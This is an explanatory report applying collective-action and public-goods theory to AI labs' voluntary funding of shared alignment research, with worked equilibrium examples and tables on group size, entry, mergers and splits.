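# Group size and the voluntary funding of alignment research by AI labs

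## Why might competing AI labs underfund alignment research, and what did Olson say about group size?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, pay for a good deal of it and publish many of the results. A published result helps every lab, including those that spent nothing on it, so each lab has some reason to wait for the others to pay. Economists have a long-established theory of this problem, which also affects national defence, clean air and trade-association lobbying. The theory's best-known claim, which Mancur Olson (1965) made in *The Logic of Collective Action*, is that larger groups do worse at providing things their members all want. Economists now call this the group size paradox, and Pecorino (2025), in *Group size paradox*, describes the very large literature around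 it.

Petri, a software tool that tests AI models for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests, is a fair example of the problem. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, paid to build it and in October 2025 released it as open-source software, which anyone may download and run for free. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had already tried it on 14 leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-4, and had found problems in every one. In May 2026, the project was transferred to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). OpenAI, Google and xAI can run Petri on each new model and benefit from it without having paid to develop it.

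Training methods spread in the same way. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers published Constitutional AI, a way of training a model against a written set of principles with little human input. *C3AI* (2025) added a framework for choosing and testing such principles, and *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tried the method on DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and on similar models. Outside researchers did this work, but a rival lab could have used the method on the same terms.

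### Which alignment work is a public good

A public good is something that its provider cannot stop anyone from using and that one party can use without leaving less for others. Free riding means using such a good while others pay for it. Published methods and open tools fit the definition of a public good well. Other labs can still use Petri after one lab has used it, and Anthropic cannot take back a paper once it is on the web.

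Safety work that suits only one lab's own systems is not a public good. Anthropic has written an add-on to Petri that runs the tests with a model's real system prompt (the standing instructions a lab gives it) and its real scaffold (the software wrapped around it). When an engineer connects those tests to one lab's unpublished prompts and software, only that lab benefits from the work. A training method that a lab keeps secret is not a public good either. Other labs could use it at no loss to the owner, but the owner keeps it from them. The inputs to research are private goods, since a chip or a specialist that one lab is using is not free for another. So the free-riding problem arises only for the money, staff time and compute that a lab puts into safety research open to all labs. This report calls that part of a lab's safety spending its alignment funding.

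Legal scholarship on AI has reached a similar view through different reasoning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should "strongly suspect" a shortfall in exploratory safety research, because most of the cost comes at the start, before anyone knows what the work will yield, and much of the benefit spills over to others. The paper does not measure the shortfall.

The number of labs that share this good is three on a strict count, about seven if other American companies are included, and several dozen on a generous count. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier at the end of November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four other American companies, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build models, as do dozens of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and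 ByteDance. User votes give a slightly different order. In one week's votes on the comparison site Arena, summarized in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Google model ranked first, a Meta model fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and the highest-ranked Chinese model, from Moonshot, 22nd.

### Olson's argument

Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if each of them would gain. He found the opposite assumption throughout political science and sociology, and thought it a plain mistake in logic. Every firm in a competitive industry would like a higher price, yet each keeps expanding its output, because a firm that held back would bear the whole cost and receive only a small part of the gain. Similarly, he pointed out that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though citizens benefit from law, order and defence,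 and many of them are patriots.

Olson reasoned that each member of a group compares what it pays, which is the whole cost of whatever it provides, with what it receives, which is only a fraction of the group's gain. For an AI lab, that fraction is the lab's stake, meaning the share of the benefit from safer AI that the lab itself captures.

In an invented example, three labs have resources of 100, 60 and 40 to divide between their own uses and alignment funding. Their stakes, or shares of the benefit from alignment research, are proportional to their resources, at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Each unit of research is worth 10 to the three labs together. Research gets harder as the easy results run out, so T units cost T²/2 in total and the marginal cost is T per unit. The efficient level is the total at which the labs' combined marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, which here is ten units.

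If each lab decides for itself how much to fund, the labs fund five units of research in total, though ten would be best for them as a group. The largest lab gains 5 from each unit, so it keeps funding research until another unit would cost 5, which happens at five units. The middle lab gains 3 per unit and the smallest gains 2. A sixth unit would cost more than either would gain from it, so both contribute nothing. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no lab gains by changing its own contribution while the others keep theirs.

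Olson's general rule is that a member that provides any of the good will stop when its share of the group's gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Voluntary giving would reach the efficient level only if members shared the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as its benefit.

(That level counts only what the labs gain. Many harms from AI fall on people outside the companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason why companies may invest too little in reducing them. What is efficient for the labs may therefore still be too little for everyone else.)

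A group may also fail to get any of the good. Olson expected the first unit to be unusually expensive, because many goods can't be bought in small amounts and because a group may have to set up an organisation before it can act. A single member will pay this cost alone if its own gain exceeds the full amount. Suppose a shared testing programme is worth 50, 30 and 20 to the three labs, or 100 in total. If it costs 40, the largest lab will pay for it alone. If it costs 60, no lab will, although the three together would gain 40 more than they spent.

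Olson used this test to sort groups, and called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for some of the good alone, as the largest lab does when the programme costs 40. He expected such a group to get the good, with or without an agreement. It might still fail if every member held back, expecting another to pay, but he doubted that they would all keep making that mistake forever.

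In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is paying. The programme that costs 60 puts the three labs in this position. The two larger labs would gain 80 between them and could split the cost, though each would prefer the other to pay the larger share. Olson thought theory could not determine the outcome in such a group. The good "may, or equally well may not" appear, and it will not appear without some coordination.

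A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. However much its members all want the collective good, they give nothing unless they have what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that each member receives depending on whether they contributed. Taxes and compulsory union dues work this way.

### Three claims about size

Olson's book makes three claims about the size of groups and of their members, and they need separate treatment because they can come apart.

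One of Olson's claims is that larger groups fall further short of the efficient level. Each member considers only its own share of the gain, and that share shrinks as the group grows. If ten equal labs replace the three in the example, and a unit of research is still worth 10 to the whole group, each lab gains 1 per unit. Research now stops at one unit instead of five, while the efficient level is still ten.

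Another claim is that larger groups provide less in absolute terms. Olson put this in terms of likelihood. He wrote that the larger the group, the less likely it is to obtain even a minimal amount of the collective good, and that very large groups will normally obtain none without coercion or outside incentives. Besides each member's smaller share of the benefit, he gave two reasons. In a large group, a few members are less likely to gain enough between them to cover the cost of the good, and it costs more to organise more people.

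The ten-lab example seems to support Olson, since research drops from five units to one, but this happens because the example divides a fixed benefit among more labs. If new labs join and each brings a benefit of its own, the largest of the original three still gains 5 per unit and still has reason to pay for five. In a long footnote, Olson allowed that a large group could get a little of a good if one member would have paid for it anyway and the cost stayed the same as others joined. He called the case "empirically trivial" and added that the amount would be a minute fraction of the efficient level. For published research, though, it looks close to the normal case, because a paper on how to detect deception costs as much to write for three readers as for thirty. The claim that more labs means a larger shortfall still holds in this case, but Olson's reasoning alone does not show that more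 labs means less research. Testing that claim requires a fuller model.

Olson also claimed that when members differ in size, the large ones carry a disproportionate share of the cost. He called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", but meant no moral judgement by "exploitation". Among the three labs, the largest pays the full cost of five units, 12.5, and receives a benefit of 25, so it ends up 12.5 ahead. The middle lab pays nothing and ends up 15 ahead.

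By Olson's reasoning, the largest lab could rarely make a believable threat to stop funding alignment research unless the others contributed, because it would lose the most by carrying out the threat. He conceded in a note that income effects, which his simple case leaves out, would tend to keep the largest member of a group from paying for everything. A member that has spent heavily on the good has less money left and values it more highly, while a member that gets the good free is in effect richer and may want to buy some more of it. How unequally the members share the cost once these effects are included is a question for later models.

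### What kind of group are the labs?

Olson also distinguished between exclusive and inclusive shared goods, which matters for companies that compete. An exclusive good is fixed in amount, so what one member takes, another loses. His example was a high price in a market. Only so many units will sell at that price, so each firm would be glad to see the others leave. An inclusive good expands to cover newcomers, and the members of a group that seeks one usually welcome them because they may help with the cost. Whether a good is exclusive or inclusive depends on what the group is trying to achieve, so the same firms can be rivals over price and allies over a tariff.

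Labs are an exclusive group when they sell access to their models, but they appear to be an inclusive one with respect to published alignment research. The two roles are hard to separate in practice because a lab can spend the money it saves by free riding on competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of labs in a race, finds that publishing safety results has different effects from publishing capability results, and rivalry changes the incentives enough to need its own analysis.

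If the goal is inclusive, the labs probably do not form what Olson called a latent group. Labs put their names on what they publish, and if one of the leading three stopped publishing alignment work, the other two would notice within months. Counting the dozens of smaller developers would not change this much. Olson warned against judging a group by its size alone. A group with very unequal members is more likely to obtain its collective good than an equal group of the same size, because some member has a lot to gain from it.

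Whether the labs form a privileged or an intermediate group seems to depend on how much the particular piece of research costs. Petri looks like the work of a privileged group. One lab, Anthropic, paid for it and had reason to, since by Mitchell's account it has used the tool to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic may also have had a selective incentive, because a flattering comparison with rivals benefits only the lab that publishes it. When Anthropic published Petri's scores for its own and its rivals' models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk frontier model, slightly ahead of GPT-5, although the company described the evaluation as very provisional.

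If a long exploratory programme would cost more than even the largest lab could expect to get back, the labs are an intermediate group with respect to it, and it will not happen unless some of them coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for such coordination. It argues that there is a real risk that competition will push labs into a race in which model development outpaces safety investment, and it proposes joint safety research as one way to avoid this. Olson's theory gives some reason for hope, since a few large firms that can watch each other are better placed to agree than a large group would be, but it does not predict that they will agree.

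### AI safety as a global public good

The fullest attempt to apply this framework to AI is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations. In it, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define AI safety broadly to cover accidents, misuse and other harms, with alignment research as one part. They find that companies together invest less in safety than would be best for society, because each firm pays for its own safety work while others share the benefits, so each can rely on the others' efforts. They say the same of governments and research institutions.

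They also apply Olson's idea of a privileged group to states. A great power might pay for AI safety in its own interest, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that suit it, and the rest of the world would benefit too. They add that great powers acting alone could also speed up the race between them and undo some of the good. This differs from claiming that one lab gains enough to fund alignment research alone, because a state captures benefits across its whole population and so has a far larger stake than any company.

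Much of the paper is about problems with the framework. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build advanced AI may find it easier to avoid blame. Poorer countries could come to see safety requirements as a barrier to their own development. The paper also suggests that the label could discourage companies from working on safety, because a firm has less reason to make safety advances if it expects to have to share them while still bearing their cost.

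The hardest problem for alignment funding in particular is that much safety work also makes AI systems more capable, or needs capable systems to begin with. The paper calls this the "safety-capability paradox". It lists monitoring tools, test protocols, procedures for handling incidents, and shutdown mechanisms as easy to separate from capabilities. It lists technical alignment research, along with research into supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, as work that is not easy to separate. If this is right, a lab that publishes an alignment method may also help its competitors improve their products. Petri mostly avoids this problem because it is a testing tool, but a new training method may not. A lab could have good commercial reasons to keep such a method private, even if it would happily have paid for the research.

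## How does the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model decide what each lab gives?

Olson's arithmetic leaves out budgets. The largest of the three labs compares the value of one more unit of research with its cost, without considering how much money it would have left. Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian include budgets in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each party in their model has a fixed sum to divide between its own use and a shared good, and the model determines who gives and how much.

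Economists knew before the 1986 paper that such giving falls short. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) credits that finding to papers from the 1970s and early 1980s, which left open how the shortfall changes with the number of potential givers. The 1986 paper proved that the model has exactly one outcome and gave a nearly complete account of how that outcome changes when resources change. The results surprised most specialists, who "thought they already knew" the model, as Andreoni and Kanbur put it in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007).

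### What a lab chooses

Each lab starts with resources w. It keeps x for its own uses and gives g to alignment, so x + g = w. The labs' gifts add up to total funding, G, and each unit of resources given adds one unit to G, whichever lab gives it. A lab cares only about its own x and the total G, not who gave it.

An AI lab's resources are mostly money and the computing power that money buys. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. In the model, w is the part of these resources that a lab can divide up in one period, such as a year.

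In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs split their compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three run on the same chips, so more for one means less for the others. A lab's own uses, x, include serving customers, capability research, and any safety work it keeps to itself.

The model assumes that a unit of alignment research costs every lab the same. This is probably not exactly true, since a lab with better models or more experienced researchers may get more research from the same money. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) extends the model to costs that differ between contributors.

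Each lab takes the others' gifts as given. Suppose a lab has 100 and the others give 20 between them. The lab can give nothing and leave total funding at 20, give 1 and raise it to 21, and so on up to giving all 100 and raising it to 120. This puts it in nearly the same position as a lab that has 120 and funds the whole of G by itself. (Cornes and Hartley call the 120 the lab's "full income".) The one difference is that it can't choose a total below 20, because it can't take the others' gifts and spend them on itself.

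Each lab in effect decides how large it wants total funding to be. If the other labs' gifts add up to less than that, it makes up the difference. Otherwise, it gives nothing.

### Why a company would care about total funding

In the running example, a lab's payoff is ln x + ln G. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much to a lab as going from 50 to 100. Each additional unit of research is therefore worth less than the last while its cost stays fixed, whereas in the Olson example the worth was fixed and the cost rose.

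A profit-seeking company's payoff can include research it could get for free, because the company has to survive to earn a profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising AI firms that both lose all future profit if a disaster strikes, whichever of them is ahead at the time. Each firm therefore has a reason to want the disaster avoided, even though neither cares about anyone else's losses. Safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls, so the paper's model can't show what labs would pay for, but its reasoning about profit still applies here.

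Maximising expected profit can lead to the payoff in the example, ln x + ln G. Suppose that a lab's profit is proportional to x, the amount it keeps for its own uses, and that the chance of avoiding a disaster is proportional to G, total alignment funding. The lab's expected profit is then proportional to x × G. Since ln x + ln G is the logarithm of x × G, a lab that maximises one also maximises the other. The second assumption is strong, because it means that doubling the funding doubles the chance of avoiding a disaster. If research helps less than that, ln G gets a smaller weight in the payoff.

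Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This fits the model to the extent that a lab can use such tools regardless of who paid for them. The model leaves out selective incentives, such as a good reputation among customers or recruits.

A lab might also care about people outside the company, which would put more weight on ln G. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight this adds. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays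 down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, though a document written for investors may not be the best guide to that willingness.

### Solving the example

A lab that gives one more unit to alignment loses 1/x from having less for its own uses and gains 1/G from the larger total. It keeps giving as long as the gain is bigger, and stops when the two are equal, which happens when x = G. A contributor therefore keeps for itself exactly as much as the total that all the labs give, and its gift is

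g = w − G.

Summing this equation over all contributors gives G on the left and their combined resources minus G times the number of contributors on the right. Total funding is therefore the contributors' combined resources divided by one more than the number of contributors.

The remaining step is to find which labs contribute. If all three did, the total contribution would be 200/4 = 50, and the smallest lab, with 40, would have to give minus 10. It can't, so it gives nothing. The other two have 160 between them, so the total contribution is 160/3, or about 53.3. The largest lab gives 46.7 and the middle lab 6.7.

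| Lab | Resources | Gives | Keeps | Worth to the lab of one more unit of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 100 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 60 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 1.00 |
| Smallest | 40 | 0 | 40.0 | 0.75 |
| All three | 200 | 53.3 | 146.7 | 2.75 |

(The last column measures worth in units of the lab's own uses, and equals x/G. Gifts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

This is an equilibrium because no lab can raise its payoff, which increases with x × G, by changing its own gift. The largest lab's product is 53.3 × 53.3, or 2,844. Giving one unit more or less would lower it to 2,843, and giving nothing would lower it to 667, because total funding would drop to the middle lab's 6.7. The middle lab's product is also 2,844, and it would fall to 60 × 46.7, or 2,800, if that lab stopped giving. The smallest lab's product is 40 × 53.3, or 2,133, and giving one unit would lower it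 to 2,119.

The two contributors keep the same amount for their own uses, although one started with 40 more than the other. Andreoni and Kanbur list among the paper's surprises that givers with the same preferences all keep the same amount, whatever they started with. The middle lab also gives something here, whereas it gave nothing in Olson's example. This difference is the income effect that Olson conceded in his note.

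### How a lab responds to the others

Write R for what the rest of the labs give. Since G = R + g, the rule for a contributor becomes

g = (w − R)/2,

and a lab gives nothing if R is as large as w or larger. This is the lab's best response, the gift that suits it best given what the others do. If the others give one unit more, a contributor cuts its own gift by half a unit. Total funding still rises, but only by half of what the others added.

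These responses lead to the equilibrium. If the largest lab were alone, it would give 50. The middle lab, seeing 50, would give 5. The largest would then cut back to 47.5, the middle lab would rise to 6.25, and the largest would fall to 46.9. After a few more rounds, they would be very close to 46.7 and 6.7. The smallest lab would give nothing throughout.

Contributors also respond to money from elsewhere. Suppose a charitable foundation puts one unit into open alignment research. Either of the two contributors would cut its gift by half a unit if it alone reacted, but each also reacts to the other's cut. In the new equilibrium, each gives a third of a unit less, so the foundation's unit raises total funding by only a third of a unit. Cornes and Hartley derive the same fraction, 1/(n + 1) for n contributors, for an extra unit of the contributors' own resources.

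The model assumes that each lab knows the others' resources and contributions, though rival labs may not. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* drops the assumption about resources, and some of the 1986 results about taxes and transfers then no longer hold.

### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

The 1986 result requires both goods to be normal, which means that a lab with more resources would spend some of the extra on its own uses and some on alignment. The payoff in the example meets this condition because a lab on its own would always split its resources equally between the two. Any payoff that adds separate terms for x and G, each with diminishing returns, also meets it, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*.

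Normality limits how strongly a lab reacts to the others. When the others give one unit more, the lab is in effect one unit richer, so it wants both to raise the total somewhat and to keep somewhat more for itself. It cuts its gift, but by less than one unit. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, Ley (1996) draws two parties' responses as curves and shows that, within these limits, they cross only once. If the shared good were inferior, meaning that a richer party wants less of it, the curves could cross several times. For alignment, this would require a lab to want less total safety research as it gets richer, all else equal, which seems unlikely.

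Cornes and Hartley have a simpler way to see the result for any number of labs. They suppose a total, G, and ask what each lab would give if that were the total. In the example, each lab would give w − G, or zero if that is negative. If the total were 50, the three labs would give 50, 10 and 0, which adds up to 60, more than the supposed total. If it were 60, they would give 40, 0 and 0, which is less. As the supposed total rises, the labs' combined gift falls without jumps, so the two are equal at exactly one total, 53.3.

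Two economists, Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser, independently told Bergstrom, Blume and Varian that their uniqueness theorem was right but the original proof was wrong. In *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992), the three replied that they preferred to think of the proof as "unduly opaque rather than wrong", and published a clearer one, two pages long.

The new proof assumes that there are two equilibria, one with a larger total than the other. Normality means that each lab that gives in the larger-total equilibrium would keep no more for itself in the smaller-total one, so it would give at least as much there. But then these labs alone would give at least the larger total, so the other total could not be smaller. The two totals must therefore be the same. Since the total determines what each lab gives, the contributors and their gifts must be the same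 too.

This is a firmer prediction than Olson thought possible for small groups, mainly because the model lets labs buy alignment research in any amount. The shared testing programme that cost 60 could only be bought whole. With a good like that, paying nothing and sharing the cost can both be equilibria, and the 1986 theorem does not apply. The theorem suits steady spending on researchers and compute better than it suits a single large project.

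### How far the labs fall short

A lab that keeps x for its own uses values one more unit of alignment funding at x/G, where G is total alignment funding. The three labs together therefore value that unit at the total they keep divided by G. At the efficient level, this combined value equals the unit's cost of 1, so the labs give as much to alignment in total as they keep. They have 200 in all, so the efficient total is 100.

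The labs reach 53.3, a little over half. One more unit would cost 1 and be worth 2.75 to the three labs together. No lab pays for it because each counts only its own benefit, which is 1 for the two larger labs and 0.75 for the smallest. None of the labs has made a mistake, and all of them may know how much benefit they are forgoing.

The argument doesn't depend on logarithms. A lab stops contributing when it values one more unit at exactly its cost, so if another lab also values that unit, the group values it at more than its cost. Ley notes that, for two parties with smooth preferences, the equilibrium can be efficient only if neither gives anything.

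All three labs would do better if they gave 64, 24 and 12. Total funding would be 100, and they would keep 36, 36 and 28. The value of x × G would rise from 2,844 to 3,600 for the two larger labs and from 2,133 to 2,800 for the smallest. But this isn't an equilibrium, because each lab would gain by cutting its own gift if the others didn't change theirs.

How the labs share the cost also matters. If every lab gave half its resources, the total would again be 100, but the smallest lab's payoff would be 20 × 100, or 2,000. That is less than it gets by free riding, so it would reject this seemingly fair rule.

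The equal weights on ln x and ln G make the sums easy but the labs unusually generous, since a lab on its own would give half of what it has. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that labs racing at full speed put 5 per cent of their compute into safety. For a lone lab to give 5 per cent, the weight on ln G has to fall to 1/19, which means that doubling total funding raises the chance of survival by only about 4 per cent of its previous value. With that weight, the largest lab gives 5 and the other two give nothing. The efficient total is 10, so the labs still give about half of what would be best for them together, but the middle lab is now a free rider, as in Olson's example.

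## How do total and per-lab funding change as labs are added?

Olson expected larger groups to provide less of a shared good, both in total and relative to the efficient level. The Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model supports the relative claim. Whether the total falls depends on whether a new lab brings new money into AI or takes money the existing labs would have had, and on whether it takes a share of the benefit from safer AI.

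### Equal labs

The comparison is simplest when all the labs are the same size. In the table's "new money" case, each lab arrives with resources of 100. In the "fixed pool" case, the labs divide 100 equally. Both cases use the payoff from the running example, ln x + ln G. In the "divided benefit" case, alignment research is worth 20√G in money to the labs together, and each lab's payoff is an equal share of that value, minus the lab's own contribution.

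| | 1 lab | 2 labs | 5 labs | 10 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New money: total funding | 50 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.9 |
| New money: each lab gives | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| New money: share of efficient level | 100% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| Fixed pool: total funding | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Fixed pool: each lab gives | 50 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Fixed pool: share of efficient level | 100% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
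| Divided benefit: total funding | 100 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Divided benefit: each lab gives | 100 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Divided benefit: share of efficient level | 100% | 25% | 4% | 1% |

When each added lab brings new money, n labs give 100n/(n + 1) in total, or 100/(n + 1) each. A second lab gives 33.3, but the first cuts its gift from 50 to 33.3 in response, so the total rises by 16.7. A tenth lab gives 9.1, and the other nine cut their gifts by a combined 8.2.

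The total never reaches 100, however many labs join. Each contributor gives w − G, so a lab with w = 100 would give nothing if the total reached 100. McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing And the Equilibrium Provision*, describe the same ceiling for any group of identical members. As the group grows, each gift shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches the amount that would make every member stop giving if an outsider supplied it.

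The efficient level is half of the labs' combined resources, or 50n, so it grows without limit as labs are added. Voluntary funding reaches only 2/(n + 1) of that level. Equal labs would reach half of it on the strict count of three frontier labs and a quarter on the wider count of seven. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, find the same pattern when a group of unequal members grows by copying every member the same number of times. The voluntary total stays below a fixed amount while the efficient total grows without limit.

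When the labs share a fixed pool of 100, total funding is 100/(n + 1), which falls from 50 with one lab to 9.1 with ten. Each contributing lab keeps an amount equal to total funding for its own uses, so a lone lab keeps 50, while ten labs keep 9.1 each, or 90.9 between them. The efficient level stays at 50, so the fraction of it that the labs fund falls exactly as it did when each added lab brought new money.

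A divided benefit gives the steepest fall. One more unit of research is worth 10/√G to the labs together and 10/(n√G) to each of them. A lab stops giving when that equals the unit's cost of 1, which puts total funding at (10/n)². The efficient level is 100 throughout, and ten labs reach 1 per cent of it. (The model fixes only the total in this case, and the table assumes that the labs split it equally.)

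### Why the total can rise

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed within Olson's framework that larger groups don't always provide less in total. He identified an income effect, which can raise the total as a group grows, and a congestion effect, which can lower it when newcomers use up some of the good. He concluded that the total rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones.

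In *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*, McGuire (1974) reached the same conclusion for public goods. In *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, Okuguchi (1984) extended McGuire's model to members with different preferences and found that the total still rises under a fairly mild assumption about those preferences.

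Chamberlin points out that Olson's book covers only the case without an income effect, in which members give one unit less for every unit that others give. Suppose each lab receives the whole 20√G instead of a part of it, and still pays in money. Every lab then wants total funding of exactly 100. If one lab already provides that, the others have no reason to add anything, so the total is 100 with one lab or with ten. In the new-money case, a contributor gives only half a unit less for each unit that others give, so the total can grow as labs are added.

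The size of this effect depends on how much the labs care about alignment, and the running example probably exaggerates it because its labs are unusually generous. With the smaller weight of 1/19 on ln G, a contributor cuts its gift by 0.95 of a unit for each unit that others give, which is close to Olson's full unit. One lab with resources of 100 gives 5, ten such labs give 5.24 in total, and no number of them would give more than 5.27. The efficient total rises from 5 to 50 as one lab becomes ten. So Chamberlin and McGuire are right that adding labs raises total funding, but if labs spend only a small part of their resources on alignment, more labs of the same size would add almost nothing.

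Published research may also suffer a little from congestion, for instance if a few specialists have to help every lab adapt a method to its own models. If each lab can use only G divided by n^0.1, every doubling of the number of labs makes the research about 7 per cent less useful to each. With new money and the original equal weights, the usable amount rises from 50 for a lone lab to about 72 with nine labs, then falls. Any congestion of this form eventually outweighs the income effect, because it keeps growing as total funding approaches its ceiling.

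All of this assumes that labs can buy research in any amount. For a project that must be paid for in full or not at all, Oliver and Marwell argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost rises with the number of people who share the good. A larger university department needs more computer terminals, so a member who buys one for everyone benefits less from it. A software licence for the whole computer costs the same however many people use it, so additional users don't make the purchase worse for the buyer.

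When a shared good costs the same however many people use it, a larger group is more likely to include someone who will pay for all of it. Oliver and Marwell give the example of connecting a computer centre to an international network, where each user has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing and able to pay the fee. The chance that at least one user will pay is about 10 per cent with ten users, about 60 per cent with 100 and close to certainty with 1,000. If each lab had a one in ten chance of gaining enough to fund a shared testing programme alone, the programme would have a 27 per cent chance of being funded with three labs and a 96 per cent chance with thirty. New labs are often much smaller than the leaders, though, so the real odds would improve more slowly.

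### When giving gets harder

Larger groups do not necessarily do worse, even when their members must divide the benefit. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray modelled groups that compete for a prize, where a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. The members of the winning group divide some or all of the prize. Each member of a larger group gets a smaller share, but the work is also spread over more people, and ten people can each spare one hour more easily than one person can spare ten hours.

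The result depends on how quickly a member's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, rises with effort. Esteban and Ray measure this with an elasticity, the percentage rise in marginal cost when effort rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, larger groups are more likely to win even when members divide the whole prize. If it is 1, as when cost is proportional to the square of effort, group size does not affect the chance of winning a fully divided prize. At 0.5, a larger group still does better if at least half of the prize's value to each member comes from a part they do not have to divide.

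(Winning more often does not make the members better off. When they divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group has a lower expected payoff.)

Pecorino and Temimi (2008) found in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* that these results also hold in a standary public-good model without competing groups. For example, in the divided-benefit case, if a gift of g costs a lab g²/2 instead of g, total funding is 4.6 for any number of labs. If it costs g³/3, the total rises from 2.5 with one lab to 6.3 with ten.

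Pecorino and Temimi then added a small fixed cost of taking part. If the good is rival enough, large groups again provide none of it, as Olson predicted. In the version where a gift costs g²/2, a lab that contributed alone would gain 3.8 in a group of five and 1.5 in a group of ten. If setting up a research team costs a further 2, contributing alone would still be worthwhile for a lab in the group of five, but not for one in the group of ten.

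Rising costs seem unlikely to help large groups of AI labs in this way. The cost has to rise with each lab's own effort. If research gets harder because the whole field has used up the easy results, as in the earlier Olson example, spreading the work over more labs does not help. Also, with a payoff of ln x from a lab's own uses, the elasticity is g/x. For a lab that gives 5 and keeps 95, this is about 0.05, far below 1. A shortage of experienced alignment researchers inside each lab could make the marginal cost rise faster.

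### Entry, merger and a split

The three labs in the running example are unequal, so the size of a new lab matters too. The table shows what happens if a lab with resources of 70 enters, if the two largest labs merge, and if the largest splits into two labs of 50.

| | Labs' resources | Their gifts, in the same order | Total funding | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100, 60, 40 | 46.7, 6.7, 0 | 53.3 | 100 |
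| Entrant with 70 | 100, 70, 60, 40 | 42.5, 12.5, 2.5, 0 | 57.5 | 135 |
| Two largest merge | 160, 40 | 80, 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Largest splits | 60, 50, 50, 40 | 20, 10, 10, 0 | 40 | 100 |

To check quickly whether a new lab will change total funding, McGuire and Shrestha hold the total at its old level and calculate what the lab would give. At a total of 53.3, a lab with 70 would give 16.7, so adding it raises the total. The other labs' gifts would stay the same if the new lab had 53.3 or less, because it would give nothing.

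Once all the labs have adjusted, the entrant gives 12.5. The two earlier contributors each cut their gifts by 4.2, so the total rises by only a third of the entrant's gift. Every existing lab is better off, as long as the entrant takes none of its revenue. Total funding still falls as a share of the efficient level, from 53 to 43 per cent.

Adding more labs with 70 would raise total funding towards 70 but never above it. The middle lab would stop giving after the second of these labs joined, while the largest would always give at least 30, however many joined. McGuire and Shrestha point out that the limit depends on which kind of lab is added, and it would be higher if more of the largest labs joined too.

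Merging the two largest labs has a much bigger effect than adding a lab. Separately, they give 53.3 of their combined 160, because each ignores the other's gain. Once merged, they give half, or 80. If x × G again stands for expected profit, their combined profit rises about 12 per cent, from 5,689 to 6,400. The smallest lab's profit rises 50 per cent, from 2,133 to 3,200, although it still pays nothing.

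Splitting the largest lab in two has the opposite effect. The halves give 20 between them, down from the 46.7 that the whole lab gave. The middle lab, now the largest, raises its gift from 6.7 to 20, but that makes up for only half of the loss. The halves earn a combined profit of 3,200, up from the whole lab's 2,844, while both of the other labs are worse off. Owners could therefore gain by breaking up a lab even though total funding would fall.

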